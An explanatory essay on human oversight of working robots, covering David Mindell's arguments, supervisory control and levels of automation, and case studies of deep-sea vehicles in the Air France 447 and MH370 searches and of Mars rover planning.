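# Human oversight of deployed robots in the deep ocean, aviation, space and on the road

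## The argument that working robots depend on people

Robots do costly or dangerous work in places people cannot easily go, such as the sea floor, the surface of Mars and the air above a battlefield, and some now carry passengers through city traffic. Few work alone. People approve their plans, watch their instruments, service them between trips and can step in at set moments. These arrangements are called human oversight. Engineers disagree about how much oversight a capable robot needs and whether it should decrease as the technology improves.

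David Mindell, a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who began his career building deep-ocean robots, thinks experience has settled much of the question. In *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell (2015) examined robots used in the ocean, aviation, war and space, and concluded that where lives and resources were at stake "we have reined in the autonomy". Autonomy here means a machine's capacity to choose and carry out actions for some period without a person commanding each one. He words the conclusion more carefully in the opening chapter, where he writes that people "tend to add more human approvals and interventions" as robots come closer to settings with real lives and resources at stake.

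Mindell contrasts this conclusion with three beliefs that he calls myths. One is the myth of linear progress, the idea that technology moves from human presence to remote control and then to machines that need no people. His example is the political scientist Peter W. Singer, who wrote that policymakers and the technology itself were both pushing humans out of the loop. Mindell sees no such natural direction and argues that crewed, remote and autonomous vehicles develop side by side and change one another. For instance, new robotic techniques for servicing spacecraft changed how astronauts repaired the Hubble Space Telescope.

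The myth of replacement holds that machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell compares it to the early hope that railways would replace horses. Trains were poor substitutes for horses, and succeeded when people learned to do new things with them. Of the three myths, this one has the most research against it. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, point out that operators who receive automation also receive the extra job of monitoring it. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, add the law of stretched systems, by which organisations use the effort a new tool saves to demand more work at a faster pace. These findings show that automation changes human work, but not that it never reduces it. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that there is a good case for minimising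 human involvement in some jobs, such as parts of industrial manufacturing.

The remaining myth is full autonomy, the belief that robots can operate entirely on their own. Mindell writes that a machine independent of all human direction would be useless, and that "only a rock is truly autonomous", if even a rock is. He expects to find a "wrapper of human control" around any apparently autonomous system, making the machine useful and bringing back its data. He draws support from the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense. The report states that no system is fully autonomous, any more than a soldier or a sailor is, and that all autonomous systems are "joint human-machine cognitive systems". The board meant that people and computers share the perceiving, planning and deciding that a mission requires, so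 the computer's role is only part of the system an engineer has to design.

If people are always somewhere in the system, calling a vehicle manned or unmanned tells us little. Mindell instead asks where the people are (on a ship, inside the machine, or in an office), who they are (pilots, scientists, managers, or workers without special training), what they are doing (flying the craft or interpreting its data), and when they are doing it. A person may act in real time or after the delay of a radio signal from another planet. Mindell remarks that working with an automated system "can be like cooperating with a ghost", since the people who wrote its software may have done so years earlier.

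### How people supervise a machine

Much of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from 1970s research on undersea work. In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and sometimes intervenes, while a computer handles the moment-to-moment control. For example, to take a nut off a bolt with an experimental manipulator arm at MIT, the operator guided the arm to the nut, recorded the positions and entered commands to grip, turn 180 degrees and pull. If the arm met resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the computer repeated the turn. Once there was no resistance, the computer stopped and returned control to the operator. The operator could interrupt at any time by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick.

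The human part of such work can be tedious even when it carries great responsibility. In *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), the National Research Council observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Supervision differs according to when the person decides. Under action by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Under action by exception, the machine announces an action and carries it out unless a person objects. In the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, made a similar division for military drones, with direct control by an operator as a third category. The difference between consent and exception is greatest when the supervisor is distracted, slow or out of contact, because a machine that needs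 consent will wait for a response while one that runs by exception will go ahead without it.

With prior approval, people decide even earlier. They authorise a rule or a plan in advance, and the machine then applies it without further approval.

An approval chain is the ordered series of people who must agree before a robot may act. An intervention point is a place or moment at which a person can stop, redirect or take over the robot, and a handover is the transfer of control between machine and person, in either direction. Remote assistance is narrower than remote control because the distant person only gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. A robot that cannot continue or loses contact needs to put itself in a safe state, which depends on its surroundings. An undersea vehicle may surface, a spacecraft near a station may back away, and a car may pull over.

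A cargo helicopter that Mindell helped to develop for the US Navy's research office shows why engineers design in a way for people to intervene. The aircraft had no pilot and used a laser scanner to choose its own landing zone. The marine waiting on the ground for the supplies would not be a pilot and would have only 15 minutes of training. Mindell recounted at Google that when the engineers described the plan to people with experience in Iraq and Afghanistan, they were horrified at the thought of a ten-ton machine bearing down on them at 100 knots. So the engineers built in about a minute of negotiation during the approach, when the marine could tell the helicopter to go away, abort, circle or choose another zone. They also limited the aircraft to a few simple modes, each with complicated algorithms inside, so that the marine could predict what it would do next.

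### The scale from 1 to 10

The best-known way of describing how much a machine does for itself is a scale of ten levels of automation from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. (A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance.) Suppose that the sonar of an undersea survey vehicle shows something that might be a wreck. Six of the ten levels would then look like this:

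| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person reads the sonar, decides what to do and gives the command. |
| 4 | The computer picks out one course, turning back for a closer look, and a person may follow it or not. |
| 5 | The computer proposes the turn and makes it only if a person approves. |
| 6 | The computer announces the turn and makes it unless a person objects in time. |
| 7 | The computer makes the turn and afterwards informs a person. |
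| 10 | The computer decides whether to turn, and whether to inform anyone. |

Action by consent is level 5 on the scale and action by exception is level 6. Moving up that one level means the robot acts when nobody answers, instead of waiting.

Mindell places the best design near the middle, at what he calls the "perfect five". One reason he gives is that to remove the person altogether, engineers would have to understand the task and its surroundings completely before the trip began. People on the spot regularly notice things that nobody foresaw. He also argues that the middle is the harder engineering problem, so the most automated machine is not necessarily the most advanced. His favourite example is the Apollo spacecraft. He says its digital computer gave the astronauts finer control over the landing instead of turning them into passengers.

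Mindell's five differs slightly from level 5 of the original scale in the table, at which the computer waits for approval. He means a system that people can move up and down the scale as the situation changes, by switching functions on and off. A vehicle that ran at level 8 for most of a voyage and dropped to level 2 when in trouble would seem to qualify.

Bradshaw and colleagues reject the single scale because, they argue, "autonomy" covers two different things. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. A machine can have much of one and little of the other. If its owners don't let a competent machine use its competence, the result is under-reliance. Their example is NASA's early Mars rovers. If the owners give a machine more freedom than its competence warrants, the result is over-trust. A single scale cannot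 distinguish a capable machine that is tightly controlled from a weak one that needs constant help. Increasing both qualities together creates another problem, because the people around a very capable and very free machine may no longer understand what it is doing.

They give seven further reasons against the scale, of uneven strength. Two seem decisive against using it to measure autonomy. The levels do not always fall into order, because it can be unclear whether one action is "higher" than another. Autonomy also depends on the task and setting, so a thermostat that looks autonomous in ordinary conditions would not in Antarctica. The complaints that the scale ignores teamwork and gives designers too little guidance are fair, but it was not made for those purposes. The Defense Science Board noted that Sheridan's levels were a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting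 at a given moment. The trouble began when others turned them into a development plan, with each level as a milestone. In practice a vehicle performs many functions at once, and a person may control one closely while the computer controls another, so the vehicle can be at several levels simultaneously.

The criticism weakens the case for "five" as a design target. It does much less to weaken the underlying idea that people should be able to change how much the machine does, function by function, while it works. The board itself favours designs in which people and computers exchange roles during a mission, which is close to Mindell's view.

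### Three claims in one argument

Mindell argues that every useful robot depends on people somewhere in its network, that autonomy has usually been reduced when robots moved from the laboratory to the field, and that the best systems let a person direct the machine while it works. Each of these claims could be true or false independently of the others. For example, a robot might depend on its programmers even if nobody can reach it once it has left, and engineers might have reduced autonomy for forty years and been wrong to do so.

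The history claim is the one Mindell calls empirical, and he has put it in weaker and stronger forms. The weaker form, in the chapter, is that "we tend to add" approvals. The stronger form comes from a 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, in which he said that human judgment tempers autonomy in every one of the book's 30 to 40 examples. A few exceptions would refute the stronger form but not the weaker one. To refute the weaker form, a critic would need a fair sample of robots in which most kept their laboratory autonomy in the field, or gained more. The sample must be fair because Mindell chose his own cases, largely from environments where failure is very expensive.

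The roboticist Robin Murphy, who took robots into disaster zones, collected cases of machines that performed worse in the field than their makers had planned. David Woods, who researches how people and machines work together, drew on her work for what he called (Robin) Murphy's law of autonomy, which holds that a robot in the field will fall short of its intended level of autonomy, which will leave people without good enough ways to coordinate with it. Woods, Tittle and colleagues introduced the law in *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* (2004), where they blamed developers who underestimate how much coordination with human team members a real operation demands.

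Murphy's law compares a robot with its makers' plans, while the history claim compares it with its laboratory version. Both could hold for every generation of robots even if each generation were more autonomous than the last, so neither is enough to refute linear progress. To refute it, one would have to follow the same kind of robot over many years of service and find that its autonomy did not grow.

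The sources supporting the argument are also less independent than they look. Bradshaw and colleagues, including Woods, wrote their essay in response to the Defense Science Board's report, which they cite under Murphy's name. These researchers belong to a small community whose members have read and worked with one another, so their agreement should count for less than the same finding from strangers.

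The board's report also complicates Mindell's use of it. Its covering letters complain that the armed forces were using too little autonomy. The task force found that automated take-off and landing, automatic return after a lost radio link and route planning were all proven but underused. It blamed poor design, hurried deployment and operators' lack of trust. Breaking Defense reported in 2016 that a later study by the board urged the Pentagon to "accelerate its exploitation of autonomy". In space research, Balint, Beegle and colleagues (2020) likewise asked, in *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, for spacecraft that make and act on more of their own decisions under the direction of mission teams. Such complaints are good evidence that people in the field did hold autonomy back, but they are also evidence that some of that restraint was a mistake. The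 history claim therefore does not by itself establish the design claim.

The design claim needs to be tested with its own comparisons. It would be weakened if machines that nobody could direct did better at the same task than machines whose supervisors could step in, whether because the supervisors acted too late or because they overruled a machine that was right. Mindell accepted this standard of proof, at least implicitly, when he asked IEEE Spectrum's interviewer, "Who has demonstrated a fully autonomous car that is safer?" That was a strong challenge in 2015, but evidence could answer it.

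It is hard to say what could refute the claim that working robots depend on people. Someone designed the robot, someone sent it out, and someone wants the result. If each of these counts as human involvement, no useful machine could be a counterexample. Mindell's working definition adds to the problem by describing autonomy as a "human-designed means" of turning sensed data into plans and actions, which makes human involvement part of the word's meaning. A landmine, which Mindell himself brought up at Google as an autonomous weapon, satisfies the claim because people designed and buried it, even though no person decides anything at the moment it explodes.

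The best reply is that the claim, though close to a truism, reminds people where to look. Those who believe that a machine acts by itself stop asking who set its limits and who answers for the outcome. The four questions prompt them to ask again, and the answers are plain facts that differ from one robot to the next. The claim can also be made specific enough to be false, by stating how long a particular robot can do useful work with no person available, how many people it needs, and what happens to it if they fail to respond. This defence seems sufficient, but in its general form the claim cannot support any conclusion about how much autonomy a robot ought to have, since it is true of both the landmine and the closely supervised helicopter.

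### The prediction about driverless cars

In 2015, Google was developing a car with no place for a driver. Mindell expected that the fully driverless model would not be the most successful, according to MIT News in *Robots and us* (2015). Two years later, in *Q&A* (2017), he told MIT News, "The history of technology does not predict the future."

One of his reasons was that such a car would have to identify every nearby object correctly, carry perfectly updated maps and avoid all software glitches, because even minute flaws would cause thousands of deaths across a whole country's driving. He granted that human drivers make stupid mistakes, but said they also make a stream of small corrections that prevent accidents without anyone noticing. He also thought people would not be comfortable ceding control of driving to "a big, opaque corporation".

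Mindell also thought Google's design avoided the real problem of sharing control with a driver. According to Hathaway's 2016 review of *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell suspected that the company had dropped the steering wheel because sharing control is so difficult. Drivers' attention wanders, their manual skills decay, and they come to trust the automation too much. His standard example of a bad handover was the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after its autopilot handed control to startled pilots. But he thought these problems could probably be solved, and that by removing the driver Google had replaced them with problems that might not be solvable.

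He wanted instead a car that would relieve its driver in traffic jams and even permit texting, but would not let anyone sleep at highway speed. He found it hard to picture any car without a red stop button. But he told IEEE Spectrum that fully autonomous vehicles would appear in places with well-controlled conditions, such as Disney World, college campuses, military bases and centres for the elderly. Elsewhere, he said, everything known about dangerous machines controlled by complex software was a reason to keep people present to reduce the risk to life.

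## Deep-sea vehicles and the ships that direct them

In 1988 Mindell joined the Deep Submergence Laboratory of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in Massachusetts as a junior engineer. The laboratory was developing robots to explore the seafloor. Physics largely determines how closely people can direct a robot there. Radio waves fade within metres in seawater, so engineers must either run a cable down to the vehicle or communicate with it by sound. With a cable, people on the ship get live video and can correct the robot's every movement, but the robot can go only where the ship slowly follows. Without a cable, the robot can cover far more ground, but the people on the ship know little about what it has found until it comes back.

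### Jason and its control van

WHOI built Jason, a cabled vehicle about the size of a Volkswagen, so that scientists could work on the seafloor without leaving the ship. According to WHOI's *ROV Jason/Medea*, a 10-kilometre reinforced fibre-optic cable carries power and commands down and data and live video back. The cable runs first to Medea, a small sled that hangs above Jason and absorbs the ship's heaving. Medea also lights the scene and gives the pilot a view of Jason from above. Light travels the length of the cable in about a twentieth of a millisecond, so the pilot notices no delay.

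The early Jason was barely a robot. Mindell (2015), in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, recalls that its onboard computer could do little more than switch the lights and instruments on and off and run the thrusters. Even when Jason held a constant depth "automatically", a computer on the ship compared the depth reading sent up the cable with the depth the pilot wanted, then sent thruster commands back down. Engineers call this closing the feedback loop on the ship. One advantage is that the programmers sit beside the computer and can change its software during a cruise, as Dana Yoerger constantly did with the program behind the navigation display.

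The crew worked in a control van, a dark room on the back deck with a wall of monitors. The pilot flew Jason. Martin Bowen, one of the pilots, compared the work to an arcade game played with thousand-dollar bills instead of quarters. An engineer watched the vehicle's systems and ran the cable winch, and a navigator kept track of Jason, Medea and the ship. The navigator could also move the ship a few metres forward or to the side with one click on a keyboard. A data logger changed the videotapes and recorded what happened. The chief scientist usually sat directly behind the pilot and directed the dive, with ten or twenty other people looking on.

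Jason still needs about as many people. The National Deep Submergence Facility's *JASON at-sea personnel requirements* lists 19: three pilots, three navigators, three engineers and a data processor from the facility, which operates Jason, plus three watch leaders and six data loggers from the visiting science party. They work four hours on and eight hours off, with six on watch at any time, to keep the robot running around the clock.

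A robot on a cable can still be automated. In 1997 Mindell's team used Jason to map Skerki D, an ancient shipwreck 800 metres down in the Mediterranean. Computers steered the robot along lines a metre apart while the people in the van watched the results come in. In *Human, Remote, Autonomous*, Mindell reports that an archaeologist on board said the team had done in four hours what had taken him seven years at his previous site. Jason's steering was highly automated, but people chose what it looked at, and anybody in the van could have asked for a stop.

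### A dive without a cable

For searching large areas, a vehicle like Jason is hopelessly slow. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, compared the available equipment in 2010 when it was planning to search for a sunken airliner. BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) gives these indicative figures:

| Equipment | Speed | Time to turn | Endurance | Area covered per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
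| Sonar towed by a ship | 2 knots | 3 hours | 10 days | 100 km² |
| Untethered vehicle | 3 to 5 knots | 15 minutes | 1 day | about 100 km² each |
| Cabled vehicle | 0.5 to 1 knot | 15 minutes | 3 days | 5 km² |

Several untethered vehicles can also work from one ship at once. WHOI has operated three well-known types: the Autonomous Benthic Explorer (ABE), its successor Sentry, and REMUS 6000. A dive goes much the same way with each, and the BEA describes it most fully for REMUS, a torpedo-shaped vehicle that is 4 metres long and weighs 880 kilograms.

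An engineer first plans the mission by writing a script of low-level commands, using a map of the area and knowledge of the vehicle. Marine Technology News' *A New Age for Underwater Autonomy* lists commands such as following a straight line to a waypoint, surfacing and establishing a satellite link. For a wide search, the BEA's contractors had REMUS follow parallel track lines about 700 metres apart and 60 metres above the bottom. Its sonar reached up to 700 metres to each side, so neighbouring strips overlapped.

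Before launch, the ship's crew drop acoustic transponders onto the seabed and measure their exact positions from the surface. They then lower REMUS into the water in a hydraulic cradle, taking care that it does not strike the ship. From then on, REMUS controls its own depth, heading and speed. It also tracks its own movement and corrects the small errors that accumulate by exchanging coded sound signals with the transponders. On a full battery it can run for 20 hours and cover about 125 kilometres.

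During the dive, REMUS sends short acoustic messages about its condition, and an operator can redirect it over the same link. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message from 3,900 metres down takes 2.6 seconds to reach a ship directly overhead, and a reply takes as long again. This delay is tiny compared with the twenty minutes or so that a command can take to reach Mars. Low capacity is a more serious limit than delay, because acoustic modems for deep water typically carry between about a hundred and a few thousand bits per second. Echoes and noise can also interrupt them.

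Suppose that the modem sends 5,000 bits per second. A modest compressed video stream needs about 2 million. One second of video would therefore take 2,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 400 seconds to send, or nearly seven minutes, so the video would fall further behind with every second. A small still picture of 20 kilobytes would take about half a minute, which is fast enough for an occasional glimpse. The seabed survey company Ocean Infinity says its surveys produce up to 90Gb of data per hour. Even if that means gigabits rather than the larger gigabytes, an hour's data at that rate would take 208 days to send.

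Since messages may not get through at all, engineers write abort conditions into the vehicle's software before launch, which is the simplest form of prior approval. Typical conditions are a leak, a low battery, excessive depth, a failed sensor and a time limit for the mission. If one occurs, the vehicle abandons its track lines, drops a weight and floats up. In open water the surface is a good safe state, because a floating vehicle uses little power and can transmit its position until the ship arrives.

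An ordinary dive also ends with an ascent, after which the crew hoist the vehicle aboard and copy its data. According to Mindell, copying takes about 45 minutes, and processing the data for a first look takes another half hour. If a sonar expert thinks an echo deserves attention, engineers write a new plan to send the vehicle back over the spot at a height of about 10 metres with a camera and flash. A final survey maps the site with high-resolution sonar. Engineers used ABE in a similar way to look for hot springs on the seabed. They first sent it high above the seabed to search for traces of warm, mineral-rich water, then lower to map and photograph the source. In both cases people supervise the robot mostly between dives.

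### The search for Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreck, and for most of that time they were looking in the wrong places.

The BEA was in charge of the search. The aircraft's last known position and the time of its last messages placed the wreck within a 40-nautical-mile radius, an area of roughly 17,000 square kilometres. Ships first towed underwater microphones to listen for the flight recorders' beacons, but detected nothing. A towed sonar then failed to find the wreck that summer. In 2010 the BEA asked oceanographers to calculate where the floating debris had come from, and sent two ships to the area they proposed, one of them carrying three REMUS vehicles. Partway through this search, the French Navy announced that one of its submarines had recorded what might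 be the beacons. The BEA diverted the remaining ship for six days to a spot that turned out to be 40 nautical miles from the wreck. The 2010 searches covered nearly 6,300 square kilometres without finding the wreck.

The BEA then asked Metron, a consulting firm in Virginia, to work out what the failed searches implied about the wreck's location. *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2019) explains the method. Metron represented the possible crash sites by many simulated points, each weighted by its probability. When a search found nothing, Metron multiplied each point's weight by (1 − *p*), where *p* was the probability that the search would have found the wreck if it had been at that point. It then rescaled the weights to add up to 1, so points that ships had searched well lost probability to the others.

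The result depended heavily on the assumptions about the beacons. Metron assumed that each of the two had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the crash, and that the microphones would detect a working beacon within range 90 per cent of the time. The chance of detecting at least one was then 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they survived or failed together. Metron gave the second case three times the weight of the first, which produced 0.77. Suppose a patch of seabed had a 10 per cent chance of containing the wreck and the microphones covered only that patch. If they detected nothing, the probability that the patch contained the wreck would fall to 0.1 × 0.23 ÷ 0.923, or about 2.5 per cent. But if both beacons were dead, the silence was not evidence of where the wreck lay, and the probability should have stayed at 10 per cent.

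Metron therefore also drew a map on the assumption that neither beacon had worked. It showed a high probability near the centre of the circle, in waters the microphones had already covered. The BEA decided to search systematically outwards from the centre, skipping areas sonar had already covered.

The three REMUS vehicles returned in March 2011 aboard another ship, the Alucia. Twelve WHOI engineers, led by Mike Purcell, worked in 12-hour shifts while French and German investigators and representatives of Air France watched. The deck had room for only two vehicles, so the team rotated them to keep at least one searching day and night. Each REMUS followed its lines, kept its height above mountainous ground and recorded echoes, but did not have to recognise an aircraft. Mindell says the vehicles occasionally bumped into the bottom, mostly without damage.

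On 2 April, analysts noticed a cluster of echoes about 600 metres long and 200 metres wide in the data from the 18th mission. The team sent a vehicle back to take photographs, and on 3 April engineers and investigators identified an engine, a wing, part of the fuselage and landing gear. The wreck was 3,900 metres down and only 6.5 nautical miles from the aircraft's last known position. By the end of this phase, the vehicles had covered about 1,250 square kilometres in 37 missions, 24 to search and 13 to photograph or map what they had found.

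A cabled vehicle took over for the recovery. Its pilots first tried the most promising spots in the REMUS photographs but did not find the recorders' memory. They then searched in lines 5 metres apart and recovered the flight data on 1 May and the voice recorder two days later. Nobody could have scripted the search through thousands of scattered fragments in advance, so the investigators directed the pilots from a room full of video screens, much as Jason's scientists did.

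Mindell rightly presents the search as a success of people and machines working together, but it is weaker evidence that people should be able to direct a vehicle while it works. Although REMUS could receive new orders during a dive, the BEA credits the discovery to decisions people made before and between dives. The same people had also caused most of the delay by choosing the wrong areas to search. Recognising debris was the human job most likely to pass to software, and in 2019 Ocean Infinity already listed automatic target recognition among its planned developments.

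### James Kinsey's reasons for less freedom

James Kinsey joined the Deep Submergence Laboratory about 20 years after Mindell, planning to let vehicles act on their own data when they could not send it to the surface. He built mathematical models of how water from hot springs spreads through the ocean, and hoped that a vehicle could use them to follow faint traces back to their source. Over time he came to think this was a mistake, for three reasons that Mindell described at Google.

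One is missing context. Scientists on an expedition often have only a loose idea of what they are looking for, and change it as they learn more. Any rule programmed into the vehicle rests on assumptions that may not hold at the next site. When Skerki D was discovered, for example, Mindell was leading the search aboard NR-1, a small crewed Navy submarine. The expedition's chief scientist, Robert Ballard, had told him to stick to the track lines and not chase every target. About an hour into the dive, the sonar operator noticed a blob only a few pixels across, with a dense centre and a fainter ring around it. He knew that rocks do not look like that and recommended a detour, which led them to the wreck.

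An untethered vehicle following Ballard's lines would have recorded the same blob and carried on. But engineers could have noticed it in the data after recovery and sent the vehicle back, as they did with flight 447. A wreck that has lain still for two thousand years will still be there the next day, but a drifting plume may not be. Onboard decisions would therefore be most useful for targets like plumes, but missing context is also most harmful there, because engineers may not be able to send the vehicle back for something it missed.

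Kinsey's second concern was that people on the ship cannot tell a clever decision from a fault. When a vehicle suddenly heads southwest, he asked, "Is that a malfunction, or is it a part of the decision tree?" An operator who guesses wrong may abort a good dive or let a broken vehicle wander away. Better messages could solve part of this problem, since even a poor acoustic link can carry the few bytes needed for a code that means "following a rise in temperature." The operator would still have to judge whether the decision was sensible without seeing the measurements behind it.

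The third reason was money. "People like to know where their stuff is," Kinsey said, "especially when they pay a lot of money for it." The loss can also be personal. In WHOI's *Hardwired to love*, one contributor describes a robot at risk of being lost as a piece of yourself that could be gone. But this reason bears on autonomy only if more autonomous vehicles are lost more often. Vehicles that follow a set plan can disappear too. WHOI lost one, ABE, off the coast of Chile in 2010.

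Kinsey's change of mind fits Mindell's claim about history, although it is one engineer's experience, retold by someone with a thesis to support. Others at WHOI have worked in the opposite direction, toward more autonomy. WHOI's *A Robot Starts to Make Decisions on its Own* describes how Yoerger and colleagues tested ways of giving Sentry more autonomy at natural seeps on the seabed off Santa Barbara. NASA wanted this ability for exploring places such as the ocean thought to lie beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, where people could not count on contacting the vehicle when it needed a decision.

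### Under the ice

Beneath an Antarctic ice shelf, which can extend for tens of kilometres over the sea, a vehicle in trouble cannot surface and a ship cannot follow it. Acoustic messages fade or break up long before the vehicle reaches the far end of its route. Dropping a weight to float up, the standard safe response in open water, would pin the vehicle against the underside of the ice.

The University of Gothenburg sent its vehicle Ran into these conditions. In 2022 Ran spent 27 days surveying the cavity under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica, travelling more than 1,000 kilometres and reaching as far as 17 kilometres in. Its sonar maps of the ice's underside showed unexpected teardrop-shaped hollows. The researchers, led by the oceanographer Anna Wåhlin, returned in January 2024 to look for changes. Ran completed one dive but did not return from a later one. The team could not find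 it, and without the vehicle or its records could not establish what had gone wrong. British researchers had lost another vehicle, Autosub2, under a different Antarctic ice shelf in 2005.

These missions required a different quality from the one Kinsey decided to limit, so they do not refute him. Bradshaw and colleagues call the two qualities self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Ran had to be extremely self-sufficient, since it needed to navigate, avoid the ice and get home with no help. It needed little self-directedness, or freedom to choose its own goals, because people had planned its routes beforehand. Kinsey objected to a vehicle that decides for itself where the interesting science is.

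The missions limit the claim that the best systems keep a person able to direct the machine, because insisting on that under the ice would have ruled out the survey. The loss of Ran shows how serious the consequences can be, but it does not show that the risk was too great, since the 2022 data had already been recovered. No one knows whether a supervisor with a working link could have saved the vehicle. People could control whether to send it under the ice, and they chose to do so knowing that they might not get it back.

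### The MH370 search and control from shore

The largest recent test of untethered vehicles is the search for Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared over the Indian Ocean in 2014 with 239 people on board. Ocean Infinity first looked for it in 2018 with eight Hugin vehicles, the same type as Ran. Marine Technology News' *MH370 Search Comes to a Close* says each had its own mission plan and could run for about 48 hours. Like REMUS, they stored their findings on board until the crew recovered the vehicles. They covered around 120,000 square kilometres, according to Radiant Physics' *The Search for MH370 Continues into 2026* (2026), but did not find the aircraft.

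The company tried again in March 2025 and from December 2025 to January 2026. The December attempt used one ship and three Hugins. On their best day, 14 January, the vehicles covered 871 square kilometres, according to Malay Mail's *Latest Ocean Infinity sweep maps over 7,200 sq km* (2026). That is about 290 per vehicle, nearly three times the figure the BEA used for planning in 2010. The ship still limited what the vehicles could do. A technical fault forced the crew to bring one back early on 7 January. On 15 January bad weather stopped the work and the crew recovered all three, according to The Rakyat Post's *12 Years Since MH370 Disappeared, Here’s The Search Update So Far* (2026). Together, the two attempts took 28 days and covered 7,571 square kilometres, again without finding the wreck.

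Malaysia has extended the contract to June 2027 and will still pay the company its $70 million fee only if it finds the wreck. *Se reanuda la búsqueda del vuelo MH370 de Malaysia Airlines* (RTVE, 2026) reported that the search was due to resume on 6 December 2026 in the remaining 7,429 square kilometres. *Ocean Infinity’s search for MH370 due to resume on December 6* (Gartland, 2026) puts the vehicles' endurance at up to four days, compared with 20 hours for REMUS in 2011. By that measure, autonomy in this kind of work has grown almost fivefold in 15 years. This counts against a strong reading of Mindell's history claim, but his weaker version holds because people still write the plans, judge the results and decide where to search next.

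More of those people can now be on land. The search ship belongs to a class with small crews and equipment for piloting underwater vehicles from shore, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ocean Infinity Launches New Search for Lost Flight MH370*. In 2025 GB News' *MH370* reported that a control centre in Southampton was operating the vehicles by satellite. If so, the satellite link could reach only as far as the ship, and commands to a submerged, untethered vehicle still had to travel by sound, with the same limits as REMUS. Moving operators from the ship to England changes who can do the job and how they live, but it doesn't improve their view of the seabed.

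Haagensen (2026), president of data services at Ocean Infinity, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that control is "redistributed, not removed". Pilots, surveyors and the client's representatives can work from offices, and a small team on shore can oversee several vessels at once. Haagensen has a service to sell, so his confidence deserves some caution, and his admissions are more telling. He writes that working this way is more demanding because nobody may be close enough to repair a fault. Engineers must plan recovery in advance, and operators have to rely on data instead of looking for themselves. He also expects that one client representative may eventually watch more than one operation, which would save money but leave less attention for each.

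Other new projects divide the work differently. WHOI and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have built Deep Venture, an untethered vehicle that can dive to 11,000 metres. According to Ocean News & Technology's *Deep Venture AUV Reaches Full Ocean Depth In WHOI-JPL Collaboration* (2026), it can scout and map the seabed for crewed submersibles such as WHOI's Alvin. Its surveys help people decide where to go in person, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that autonomous vehicles are steadily replacing crewed ones.

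The British companies ecoSUB Robotics and Sonardyne have gone furthest in doing without a ship at launch. They have developed a seabed launch tube that holds a small, dormant vehicle. Laursen (2026), in *Comms and Control*, reports that either an acoustic signal or a preset trigger can activate the vehicle, which then releases itself and starts its mission. The station sends it position updates by sound at ranges of up to 600 metres. The companies demonstrated the idea at sea in June 2026. A person can still choose the moment of launch when using the acoustic signal, but people using the trigger make that choice when they set it, possibly long before the vehicle leaves its tube.

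## Mars rovers and the daily approval of their commands

A Mars rover can send home detailed pictures of everything around it, far more than the short messages an undersea vehicle can send its ship. But the pictures take minutes to arrive rather than seconds, which is too late for anyone to steer by them. In December 2025 Mars was about 362 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal, travelling at roughly 300,000 kilometres per second, took about 20 minutes to make the trip.

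Operators on Earth cannot drive NASA's Perseverance rover live, because a signal can take 20 minutes to travel each way. If they saw a dangerous rock in a picture and sent a command to stop, the rover would have been moving for 40 minutes by the time the command arrived. At about 4.2 centimetres per second, it would have covered 100 metres. Operators could not move it a short step at a time either. Verma, Hartman and colleagues (2022) explain in *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* that operators typically have at most one chance to send commands each Martian day, or sol. They therefore have to approve a whole day's work, and sometimes several days' work, before the rover starts it.

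### How a day's plan gets approved

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates both Perseverance, which landed in 2021, and Curiosity, which landed in 2012. Planners start from the pictures and measurements that the rover has sent to Earth through spacecraft orbiting Mars. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) calls the last relay that will arrive in time for planning the decisional pass. Curiosity's team has the rover take the pictures they need before this pass and avoids driving it away afterwards, because they would then be planning from pictures of a place it had left.

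Engineers first check that the rover is healthy and has carried out its last plan. They then tell the chair of the science group about any restrictions for the day, according to JPL's *Science Operations*, which sets out the roles for Curiosity. A fault can therefore rule out an activity before any scientist requests it.

The scientists belong to four theme groups, which cover organic chemistry, minerals, geology and the atmosphere. A leader from each group argues for the observations it wants. The chair seeks consensus, and decides when the leaders cannot agree. The scientists work from a skeleton plan that other staff have prepared in advance, with the day's main aims and guidelines on the use of time, energy and data. The rover planners, who drive the rover and move its arm, comment on the proposed targets. The plan goes forward only when both science and engineering have approved it.

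The rover planners then work out the route. For Perseverance, they sketch it on a three-dimensional model of the ground and mark keep-in and keep-out zones. Each part of the sketch expands into a block of ready-made commands, and a complex activity can need thousands of lines. The planners simulate the drive and look for anything that might damage the rover. Planning software like the kind Tech Briefs describes also checks whether the commands might break flight or safety rules.

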